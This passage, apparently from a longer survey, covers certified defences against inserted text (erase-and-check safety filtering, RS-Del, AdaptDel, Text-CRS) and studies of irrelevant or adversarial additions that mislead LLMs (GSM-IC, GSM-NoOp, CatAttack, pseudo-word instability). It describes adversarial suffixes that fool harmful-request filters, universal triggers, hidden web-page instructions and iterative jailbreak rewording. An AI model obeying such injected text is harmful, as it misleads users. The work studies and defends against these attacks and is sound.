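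GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the filter's harmful score. After nine rounds, it detected over 94% of the attacked requests and wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of safe ones. The third method, GradEC, uses gradients to choose which tokens to erase, and detected 76% of the attacked requests after 100 steps.

The attack in these tests searched for suffixes that fool DistilBERT alone. An attacker who knew about the extra erasing step could search for suffixes that also work after erasing. The detection rates are therefore upper limits, whereas the rates for the full method hold against any attacker who adds at most d tokens.

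### One vote or a majority

To compare their method with randomized smoothing, Kumar and colleagues built a majority-vote version for suffixes. It checks the same shortened requests as erase-and-check but rejects the original request only if the filter labels most of the shortened ones harmful.

If the filter labels s of the checked versions of the original request harmful, the longest suffix that this method could possibly certify has length

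$$\min\big(s-1,\ \lfloor d/2 \rfloor\big)$$

With d = 20, the majority rule can certify at most 10 added tokens, while erase-and-check certifies 20. The majority rule certifies fewer because erasing fewer than |α| tokens from P + α leaves part of the suffix in place, and in the worst case the filter labels all of these versions safe. Once they make up more than half of the versions checked, the majority rule labels the prompt safe.

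The limit s − 1 can be much lower. AdvBench requests average 16 tokens, so erasing 20 tokens from the end removes a typical request entirely. Many of the shortened versions no longer contain a harmful request, so they count against the majority. On 50 sampled requests, even these upper limits were well below the certified detection rate of erase-and-check.

Erase-and-check does better because a screening filter can treat its two classes differently, which a sentiment classifier usually can't do. Many favourable reviews contain some negative fragments, so a rule that called a review negative whenever one fragment looked negative would misjudge them. To protect both classes, the defender needs some kind of vote.

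### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) derives a certificate from a vote over many copies of a text. The method deletes each token of each copy independently with probability p, a classifier labels the copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The certificate covers insertions, substitutions and deletions by the attacker, even though the method itself only deletes tokens.

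Let m be the share of copies of the original text that vote for the winning class, and m′ the share that vote for it after the attack. The class still wins if m′ is at least a threshold v, normally one half.

Suppose the attacker inserts r tokens. A random copy of the attacked text loses all r of them with probability p^r. What remains is then a random copy of the original text, which votes for the class with probability m. Even if every other copy votes for another class,

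$$m' \ge p^r m$$

If the attacker substitutes r tokens, a copy without any of the r replaced positions is equally likely to come from either text. All other copies of the original together make up a share of 1 − p^r, so they can account for at most that much of m. The rest of m must come from the shared copies, and those votes don't change:

$$m' \ge m - (1 - p^r) = m - 1 + p^r$$

If the attacker deletes r tokens, every copy of the shorter text is also a possible copy of the original. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes those same r tokens from the original, and the rest of the copy is then distributed like a copy of the attacked text. If a share w of the attacked copies votes for other classes, then at least p^r w of the original copies do so too. That can't be more than 1 − m, which gives

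$$m' = 1 - w \ge 1 - \frac{1-m}{p^r}$$

The table shows this calculation for p = 0.9, m = 0.9 and v = 0.5. The certified radius is the largest r for which the bound is at least one half.

| Attacker's edit | Bound on m′ | At the certified radius | One edit more | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.9 × 0.9^r | 0.531 | 0.478 | 5 |
| Substitution | 0.9^r − 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.490 | 4 |
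| Deletion | 1 − 0.1/0.9^r | 0.514 | 0.460 | 15 |

(A summary table in *RS-Del* lists the insertion and deletion formulas the other way round. The underlying theorem counts the edits that turn the attacked text back into the original, so a token the attacker inserted appears there as a deletion. *AdaptDel*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, writes the direction of the edits explicitly.)

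Mixing insertions, deletions and substitutions weakens the bound no more than using the same number of substitutions alone. The certificate for the full Levenshtein distance therefore uses the substitution formula, and the example text is safe from any four edits. A defender who expects only added text can use the insertion formula, which gives a better bound.

The deletion rate limits the radius however good the classifier is. With full confidence (m = 1), the bound for insertions is 0.9^r, which is 0.531 for six insertions and 0.478 for seven. A deletion rate of 90% can therefore certify at most six inserted tokens, and covering more requires a higher rate.

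These numbers are large enough to cover a short universal trigger. Since 0.9³ is 0.729, any class with at least 68.6% of the votes keeps its majority against every possible three-word insertion, including "zoning tapping fiennes."

In practice, the defender can't compute m exactly, because a text of n tokens has 2^n possible copies. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to find a lower bound on m with 95% confidence. The certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence, unlike the guarantee of erase-and-check with a deterministic filter.

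### Malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on programs rather than prose. They used MalConv, a classifier that takes a Windows file as input, as a sequence of bytes, and labels it malicious or benign. Attackers already evade such classifiers by inserting and changing bytes.

The table gives results for one of the two collections of files. The radius covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. The last column shows the largest radius the deletion rate allows.

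| Deletion rate | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius, in bytes | Largest possible radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the classifier was correct and certifiably robust to any 128 byte edits on 91% of the files. Testing every such edited version of a file would take more than 10^308 queries. The median radii are almost as large as possible, so the classifier must have given nearly all copies of a typical file the same label. The deletion rate limited the certificates. On the second, harder collection, accuracy fell from 98.9% without deletion to 92.1% at a rate of 97% and 86.9% at 99%.

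Surprisingly, a classifier can recognize malware from one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that some clues survive heavy deletion, such as the file's size or how often each byte occurs, and that others appear in several places. They also say that the 1,000 copies together contain almost all of the file, even at a deletion rate of 99.9%, but at that rate the copies contain only 63% of its bytes on average. At 99.5%, they contain over 99%. However, the classifier processes each copy separately, so it can't combine clues from different copies.

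A radius of 128 bytes is larger than the median change made by two published attacks that alter file headers. Other attacks change tens of thousands or millions of bytes, far more than the certificate covers. RS-Del sometimes helped against these too. Of six attacks tested, four succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the undefended classifier, although no proof covers most of those cases.

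Like Kumar and colleagues, Huang and colleagues gave more protection to the class that needs it more. They lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious from 50% to 5%, and adjusted the underlying classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5% of harmless files. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 bytes for harmless ones. The rate of missed malware stayed at about 7%. Erase-and-check uses the lowest possible threshold, a single vote, and checks every permitted deletion instead of a random sample.

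### Why ordinary text tolerates less deletion

A Windows file may have hundreds of thousands of bytes, but a review may have only twenty words. The next table shows how much text remains, on average, at the deletion rate needed for each radius.

| Deletion rate | Most insertions a majority vote can cover | Left of 20 words | Left of 200 words | Left of 250,000 bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
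| 50% | 1 | 10 | 100 | 125,000 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 | 40 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 20 | 25,000 |
| 99% | 68 | 0.2 | 2 | 2,500 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, all seven words of "The acting in this film is superb" disappear in 48% of the copies. If the classifier labels an empty text negative, the positive class can get at most 52% of the votes, which isn't enough to certify even one insertion. Lowering the rate to 50% leaves more words in each copy but allows a certified radius of at most one insertion.

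Sentence-length additions need even higher deletion rates. Jia and Liang's distractor about Jeff Dean has eleven words, so a certificate covering it would need a deletion rate of at least 94%, which would leave about seven words of a 120-word paragraph. RS-Del also certifies only classifiers, and a system that has to pick an answer out of a paragraph can't do so if the answer is missing from most copies.

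Deleting larger units might help. Huang and colleagues note that their proof works for any way of dividing a sequence into chunks, and they tested it with machine instructions instead of bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 instructions, each usually several bytes long. If a defense for ordinary text deleted whole sentences, an added sentence of any length would count as one insertion. At a deletion rate of 60%, a class with at least 83.4% of the votes would keep its majority after any such addition. The classifier would have to work with 40% of the sentences, which seems more realistic for a long news article than for a short review.

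### Matching the deletion rate to the length

*AdaptDel* tries to get larger certificates by deleting more from long texts than from short ones. It builds on *CERT-ED* (2024), which applied fixed-rate deletion to ordinary text, and on the observation that longer texts usually remain recognizable after heavier deletion. For a text of n tokens, the deletion rate is

$$\psi(n) = \max\big(p_{\min},\ 1 - k/n\big)$$

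Here k is the average number of tokens that a copy keeps, and p_min is the minimum deletion rate. If texts average 200 tokens and the minimum rate is 90%, then k = 20. A text of 1,000 tokens then has a rate of 98%, and its copies still keep 20 tokens on average. For a text of 100 tokens, the minimum raises the rate from 80% to 90%, so its copies keep 10 tokens on average. The minimum lowers accuracy somewhat on short texts, but without it many of them would have a certified radius of zero.

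A variable deletion rate complicates the proof because the attacker can change the rate by adding tokens. If a text is long enough for its rate to be above the minimum, inserting r tokens raises the rate from ψ(n) to ψ(n + r). When all the added tokens are deleted, the remaining text is a copy of the original with tokens deleted at the higher rate, so copies that keep many tokens are rarer than before and copies that keep few are more common.

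To get a safe bound, *AdaptDel* assumes that the votes for the correct class came from the copies whose probability falls the most. For insertions, these are the longest copies. The method selects copies from longest to shortest until their probabilities add up to the known vote share m, then adds up the probabilities of the same copies at the new deletion rate. Because the rate depends only on length, the bound is the same for all attacked texts with equal numbers of each kind of edit, so the defender can check a few combinations of edit counts instead of every possible text.

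With full confidence and two classes, the remaining share is ψ(n + r)^r. For the 1,000-token text, this stays above one half for up to 35 insertions, compared with six at a fixed deletion rate of 90%.

The experiments used the pretrained model RoBERTa on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB, emails from SpamAssassin and a collection of unreliable news. A refined version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of tokens to keep in each group. Compared with fixed-rate deletion and the masking method of Zeng and colleagues, AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ raised the mean certified radius by over 50% on average and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by at most two points. On the Yelp reviews, most of the gain came from the longest quarter of texts, as expected.

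The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit allowed multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

### Certificates without deletion

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, certify added words in a different way. They first fill up every text to a fixed length with blank tokens. An insertion can then be described as moving a blank to the new position and changing its embedding to that of the added word. To cover insertions, their method adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings and takes a vote. If p_A and p_B are the shares of the two leading classes and σ is the strength of the noise, the standard certificate for such a vote covers changes up to a distance of

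$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 1.28σ.

The certificate limits the distance between lists of embeddings, not the number of added words. Whether it covers an added word depends on how far the word's embedding is from that of the blank it replaces, so one unusual word may exceed the limit while several others together stay within it. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for LSTM and BERT classifiers in tests with five types of attack, including word insertion. But *AdaptDel* states that certificates of this kind typically don't cover every text even one edit away. Both claims can be true because an attack that inserts synonyms or likely words uses only a small part of the vocabulary, while an edit-distance certificate has to cover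 all of it.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* limits how much each edit can change a convolutional network's output, so the guarantee comes from the network itself, without noise, deletion or thousands of copies of the text. According to *AdaptDel*, the method works only for convolutional networks, and its accuracy and guarantees are much weaker than those from random deletion.

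The table compares the five methods. The radii are not directly comparable, because the units and tasks differ.

| Method | Changes covered | Model tested | Size of the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erase-and-check | Added tokens, for harmful requests only | Llama 2, DistilBERT | Up to 30 tokens in a suffix or block, or 6 scattered |
| RS-Del | Any byte edits | MalConv | Median of 137 bytes at a 99.5% deletion rate |
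| Text-CRS | Word insertions, within a limited distance between embeddings | LSTM, BERT | A distance, not a number of words |
| Bounded Levenshtein distance | Any character edits | Convolutional networks | Weaker than with random deletion |
| *AdaptDel* | Any token edits | RoBERTa | Mean radius over 50% larger than earlier methods |

### When the certificate covers too much

Certificates for arbitrary edits cover changes that should alter the label. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one substitution away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one around that sentence must give all three the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

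A certificate that covers any one added word also covers an added "not", which can reverse a text's meaning. For short texts, a larger certified radius can therefore mean that the classifier ignores more negations.

This is less of a problem for malware. Some of the files within the certified distance of a malicious program no longer run or no longer do any harm, but labeling them malicious does little damage. In a long review, one added "not" seldom reverses the overall opinion, so a large radius is less likely to force a wrong label. A large radius is also easier to achieve for long texts, because they tolerate heavy deletion best.

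## 2023–2026: irrelevant text and large language models

None of these certificates covers a language model that works out an answer in several steps. For such models, researchers can only add text and count the mistakes. Since 2023 they have often done this with mathematics problems, where it is fairly easy to check that the added text doesn't change the correct answer.

### One extra sentence in a school problem

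Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started from GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. Just before the question, they inserted "Twenty years ago, the age of Claire's father is 3 times of Jessica's age." The answer is still 24. (The new sentence also makes Claire's father 14 at her birth, which might give a careful reader pause.)

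They built these sentences from templates that vary three things: whether the sentence is on the problem's topic, whether it names someone connected with the original characters, and whether its number is similar in size to those in the problem. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answers unchanged. The resulting test, GSM-IC (for "irrelevant context"), contains 58,052 altered versions of 100 problems.

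Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5, on 4,000 of the altered problems. The table gives Codex's accuracy in per cent with three kinds of prompt. One contains an example solved step by step, one has the model first break the problem into smaller ones, and one has it write a short program. The instruction was to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

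| Prompt | Original problems | Extra sentence | Extra sentence and instruction | All versions solved | All versions solved, with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 6 | 15 |
| Smaller problems first | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 18 | 25 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 5 | 6 |

With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5's score fell from 80.0% to 68.4%, and the instruction raised it to 71.3%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The instruction recovered less with the other prompts.

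The last two columns are closer to the worst-case objective because they count a problem as solved only if Codex solved every tested version of it, about 40 per problem. With the second prompt, a majority vote over 20 solutions raised accuracy on individual versions to 93.4%, but Codex still solved every version of only 45% of problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved every version of about 7% of problems, so the errors were concentrated in certain problems.

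Distraction may not explain all of the drop. Shi and colleagues picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. On an unselected set of GSM8K problems, the step-by-step prompt scored only 60.3%. The selected set therefore probably includes some problems that the model got right by luck, and almost any change to the text could make it fail them.

Comparing different extra sentences avoids this difficulty because every version of the problem has one. With the step-by-step prompt, Codex solved 80.7% of problems when the extra sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. The sentences did more harm when they resembled the surrounding text, as AddSent's distractors had in 2017.

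### A clause that looks relevant

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They then made the added information harder to dismiss by using statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. They call the resulting dataset GSM-NoOp because the added statements require no operation.

In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, so the correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

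The experiments covered more than 20 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Accuracy fell for every model, including by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and by a significant amount for o1-preview.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested worked examples instead of an instruction to ignore irrelevant facts. In one test, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Performance stayed within the normal variation for the models in their main comparison, although some models that were weaker on ordinary problems did much better. In another test, the eight examples came from different questions, and each solution ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

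On GSM-IC, by contrast, a single example with an irrelevant sentence had raised Codex's step-by-step accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%. The results may differ because a GSM-IC sentence usually concerns another person or quantity, while the clause about small kiwis describes the objects the model has to count.

Based on these and other results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate solutions from their training data. They also mention a narrower explanation that fits the kiwi error. School problems seldom contain a number the solver doesn't need, so a model can do well in training by using every number it sees. SQuAD may have encouraged a similar shortcut in reading systems. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

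These scores are out of date because they come from models released in 2024 or earlier. A newer model's score on plain GSM8K is a poor substitute because both tests start from problems that models can often solve.

### Cats, savings and the number 175

The sentences added in GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp are tailored to each problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for universal triggers in plain English, meaning sentences that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. They targeted reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Their method, CatAttack, needs no gradients, unlike the 2019 searches.

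Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the search ran on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same developer as the main target, DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o proposed text to put before or after a problem, V3 answered, and another model judged whether the answer was wrong. GPT-4o then used the result to revise its proposal, up to 20 times per problem. The search excluded the 382 of 2,000 problems that V3 got wrong without any addition, and found a misleading addition for 574 of the other 1,618.

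R1 was marked wrong on 114 of these 574 altered problems. When the researchers checked R1's failures by hand, they found that only 60% of the altered problems had kept their original meaning. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 valid successful attacks, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems.

Rajeev and colleagues chose three of the successful additions that didn't depend on a particular problem and put each at the end of 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often the models then answered wrongly. The second model is a smaller one trained on R1's outputs.

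| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| A fact about how much cats sleep | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| A question whether the answer could be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's abstract, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In these results, it had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter.

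The threefold increase in the last row is also doubtful. R1's error rate was 1.5% without a trigger and 4.5% when a problem counted as a failure if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer. But three triggers give the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the risk on a single attempt and the attempts are independent, three attempts with no trigger at all would produce at least one error

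$$1-(1-0.015)^3 = 4.4\%$$

of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported rate was 8.0%. A model that tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems would have a lower chance rate than this, so the triggers may still have had some combined effect. The increases for single triggers don't have this problem, but they are smaller and rest on few errors, since 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four.

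Two of the three sentences aren't always irrelevant. One test problem asks how much revenue Kim needs each month to pay back the $25,000 cost of her store in ten months, with monthly expenses of $1,500. The answer is $4,000. When the advice about saving was added, the model answered $4,625, which is right if Kim saves a fifth of her profit and repays the cost from the rest. The model seems to have read the advice as part of the problem, and a person might do the same.

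The question about 175 refers directly to the answer. In one geometry problem, R1's output identified contradictions in its own working, cited the problem's suggestion of a value around 175, and gave 175 as the answer. This error looks more like following a hint than being distracted by an unrelated fact. Only the sentence about cats is irrelevant to almost every mathematics problem, and it harmed R1's performance the least.

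The triggers also made some responses longer. With a trigger, 28.0% of R1's responses were more than one and a half times as long as its response without one, and 16.2% were more than twice as long. For OpenAI's o1, the shares were 26.4% and 9.9%. Longer responses cost more even when the answer is right. But response length varies between runs on an unaltered problem, so some responses would have exceeded these thresholds without a trigger.

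### The same score from different answers

Counting only the answers that turn wrong can exaggerate the effect of added text, but comparing average scores can hide it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After someone adds irrelevant text, 8 of its correct answers turn wrong and 8 of its wrong answers turn right:

| | Correct with added text | Wrong with added text | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
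| Correct without added text | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong without added text | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 8 answers change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The corrected answers don't help a user who relied on one that became wrong.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, designed an experiment to detect such changes. They made 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, removing any that are common in English, and strung them together into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They put each text in a separate message before the question. The pseudo-words contain almost no information, so they can't suggest an answer or change what the question means. This makes the validity rule much easier to satisfy than with a sentence about kiwis or savings.

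The questions came from four collections: MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice tests in many subjects and in graduate-level science, Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, and SimpleQA, which asks for single facts. Let s_{i0} be the probability that the model answers question i correctly without added text, and s_{ij} the probability with text j. With M texts and N questions, the average change for one question and the instability over all of them are

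$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}, \qquad \text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

The absolute value stops gains from cancelling losses. A second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses. If every answer in the table above were certain, the average change would be zero and the instability 16%. The worst-tail degradation would be 80%, because 8 of the 10 worst questions went from always right to always wrong.

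### Separating flips from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer may change even when no text has been added. Suppose the model in the example always gets the same result on 68 questions and has an even chance of getting each of the other 32 right. Two runs on the same unaltered questions would then differ on 16 of them on average, about 8 in each direction. A model that ignores the added text could therefore have produced the table.

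Repeated runs without added text show how much change to expect from chance. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without a text and twice with each of the ten texts. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its shares of correct answers in two sets of 20 runs will still differ by 12.5 percentage points on average. Taking absolute values makes every such difference look like instability.

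They therefore simulated experiments in which the added text has no effect, by drawing both sides of the comparison from the runs without it. They subtracted the average instability over 1,000 such experiments from the measured value. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 4.6%, and nearly half of that, 2.2%, was expected by chance, which leaves 2.4%.

The control matters even more for the worst tail, because choosing the most damaged questions also favors those that did badly by chance. The researchers also checked this by using half of the runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure the loss. The results were similar to the corrected ones, though mostly a little higher.

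The next table gives corrected results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column of figures. The first six models ran without reasoning, and the last two used the lowest reasoning setting available.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
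| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy didn't change, but it lost almost 20 points on its worst tenth of questions. The meaningless text did change some averages, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowering DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on SimpleQA by 5.9.

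Some of the new errors are on simple questions. With the pseudo-words added, GPT-5.4 answered 19 when asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without them, it first wrote 19, then corrected itself to 20. The added text helped in another case, where the question was which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 answered Z without the text and correctly answered E with it.

### Which answers change

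The questions that pseudo-words disrupt differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Chance errors can't explain this, because each model's changes were fairly consistent between separate halves of its runs (average correlation 0.73). Knowing which questions are disrupted for one model is therefore almost no help in predicting which are disrupted for another, whereas AddSent's distractors and many universal triggers transferred at least partly.

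Answers changed somewhat more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but uncertainty didn't predict the direction of the change. Whether a question was ambiguous made no difference. Text with real content also changed answers. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, web pages and earlier questions with their answers, and found some overlap in the questions affected. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect.

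Researchers don't yet know why this happens. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that irrelevant or random text slightly lowered most Llama models' scores for the correct answer, while related text could help. When the model had to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top answers included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia shifted the top answers towards "Spanish". Pseudo-words can't provide this kind of hint, so their occasional benefits must have another cause.

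The instability measure probably understates what a deliberate attacker could do. It averages over the ten texts before taking the absolute value, so a question counts as stable if one text makes the model fail and another helps it by the same amount. An attacker would use only the harmful text. The experiment also used random pseudo-words and didn't search for harmful ones, so it doesn't measure accuracy under the worst addition.

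### Do better models become more stable?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that robustness depends mainly on competence at the particular task, and that it tends to rise as models approach the top score on a benchmark. Part of this is simple arithmetic. An answer can flip only if it is wrong either before or after the change. If a is the accuracy without added text and a′ the accuracy with it, then

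$$\text{INS} \le (1-a) + (1-a')$$

If accuracy is 80% on both the original and the altered problems, instability can be as high as 40%. If it is 99% on both, instability can be at most 2%. A nearly perfect score on the original problems doesn't guarantee stability, because a′, the accuracy on the altered problems, must also be high. A model could score 99% on GSM8K and still be misled by an irrelevant detail, for example by subtracting the small kiwis from the total.

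Below the top of the scale, accuracy and stability can come apart. GPT-5.5 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro but only about half as unstable. Zhang and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions can make it more accurate and less stable at the same time. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU, an older and easier version of the test, before this training and 78.5% after it, while its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. (These two figures have no noise correction, but the researchers read the model's answer probabilities directly, so there was no random choice of words to correct for.)

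### What longer reasoning does

A model that reasons step by step has more opportunities to detect that a sentence is irrelevant. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes attacks less successful. The experiments used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, with no special training against the attacks.

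In the arithmetic tests, the attacker controlled a marked passage that the model had been told to ignore, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model used a web page to answer a factual question, and the attacker had hidden instructions in the page to output a certain word. As the models used more computation for reasoning, the attacks' success rates generally fell, in many cases towards zero.

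Some attacks were exceptions and became more successful at first, as the amount of reasoning increased from a very low level. Zaremba and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a model may need some computation to do what the attacker wants. For example, it has to solve a problem before it can answer with seven times the correct result.

Longer reasoning also failed to stop some attacks in which another language model kept revising a request for harmful information. The attacker often found a wording for which an answer didn't clearly break the rules, and human judges also disagreed about such cases. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't determine what a vague rule means. This attack could also reword the whole request rather than only add text to it.

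The arithmetic results don't carry over directly to irrelevant sentences. In the arithmetic tests, the model was told exactly which passage to ignore, while a model solving GSM-NoOp problems has to work out which clause doesn't matter. The attacks also counted as successful only if they produced the attacker's chosen answer. If the inserted text made the model answer 57 when the attacker wanted 42, the attack counted as a failure even though the answer was wrong.

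Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy instead, on newer models. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on MMLU-Pro at four reasoning settings.

| Reasoning | Accuracy without added text | Average change in points | Reasoning tokens without added text | Reasoning tokens with added text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.2% | −2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 87.9% | −0.6 | 129 | 119 |
| Medium | 88.8% | +0.2 | 301 | 304 |
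| High | 89.5% | −0.3 | 486 | 536 |

Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to the low setting sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Moving from medium to high didn't reduce the worst-tail degradation of either model. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made few new calculation errors, but it still sometimes misread the question or applied the wrong rule. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step similarly lowered its worst-tail degradation, from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The improvement on SimpleQA may have been smaller because reasoning can correct a miscalculation more easily than it can supply a forgotten fact.

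Added text can also change how long a model reasons. At the high setting, the pseudo-words made GPT-5.4's reasoning about 10% longer on average but gpt-oss-120b's about 20% shorter, from 2,041 tokens to 1,631. Irrelevant text therefore does not always lengthen reasoning, although CatAttack had that effect on R1 and o1.
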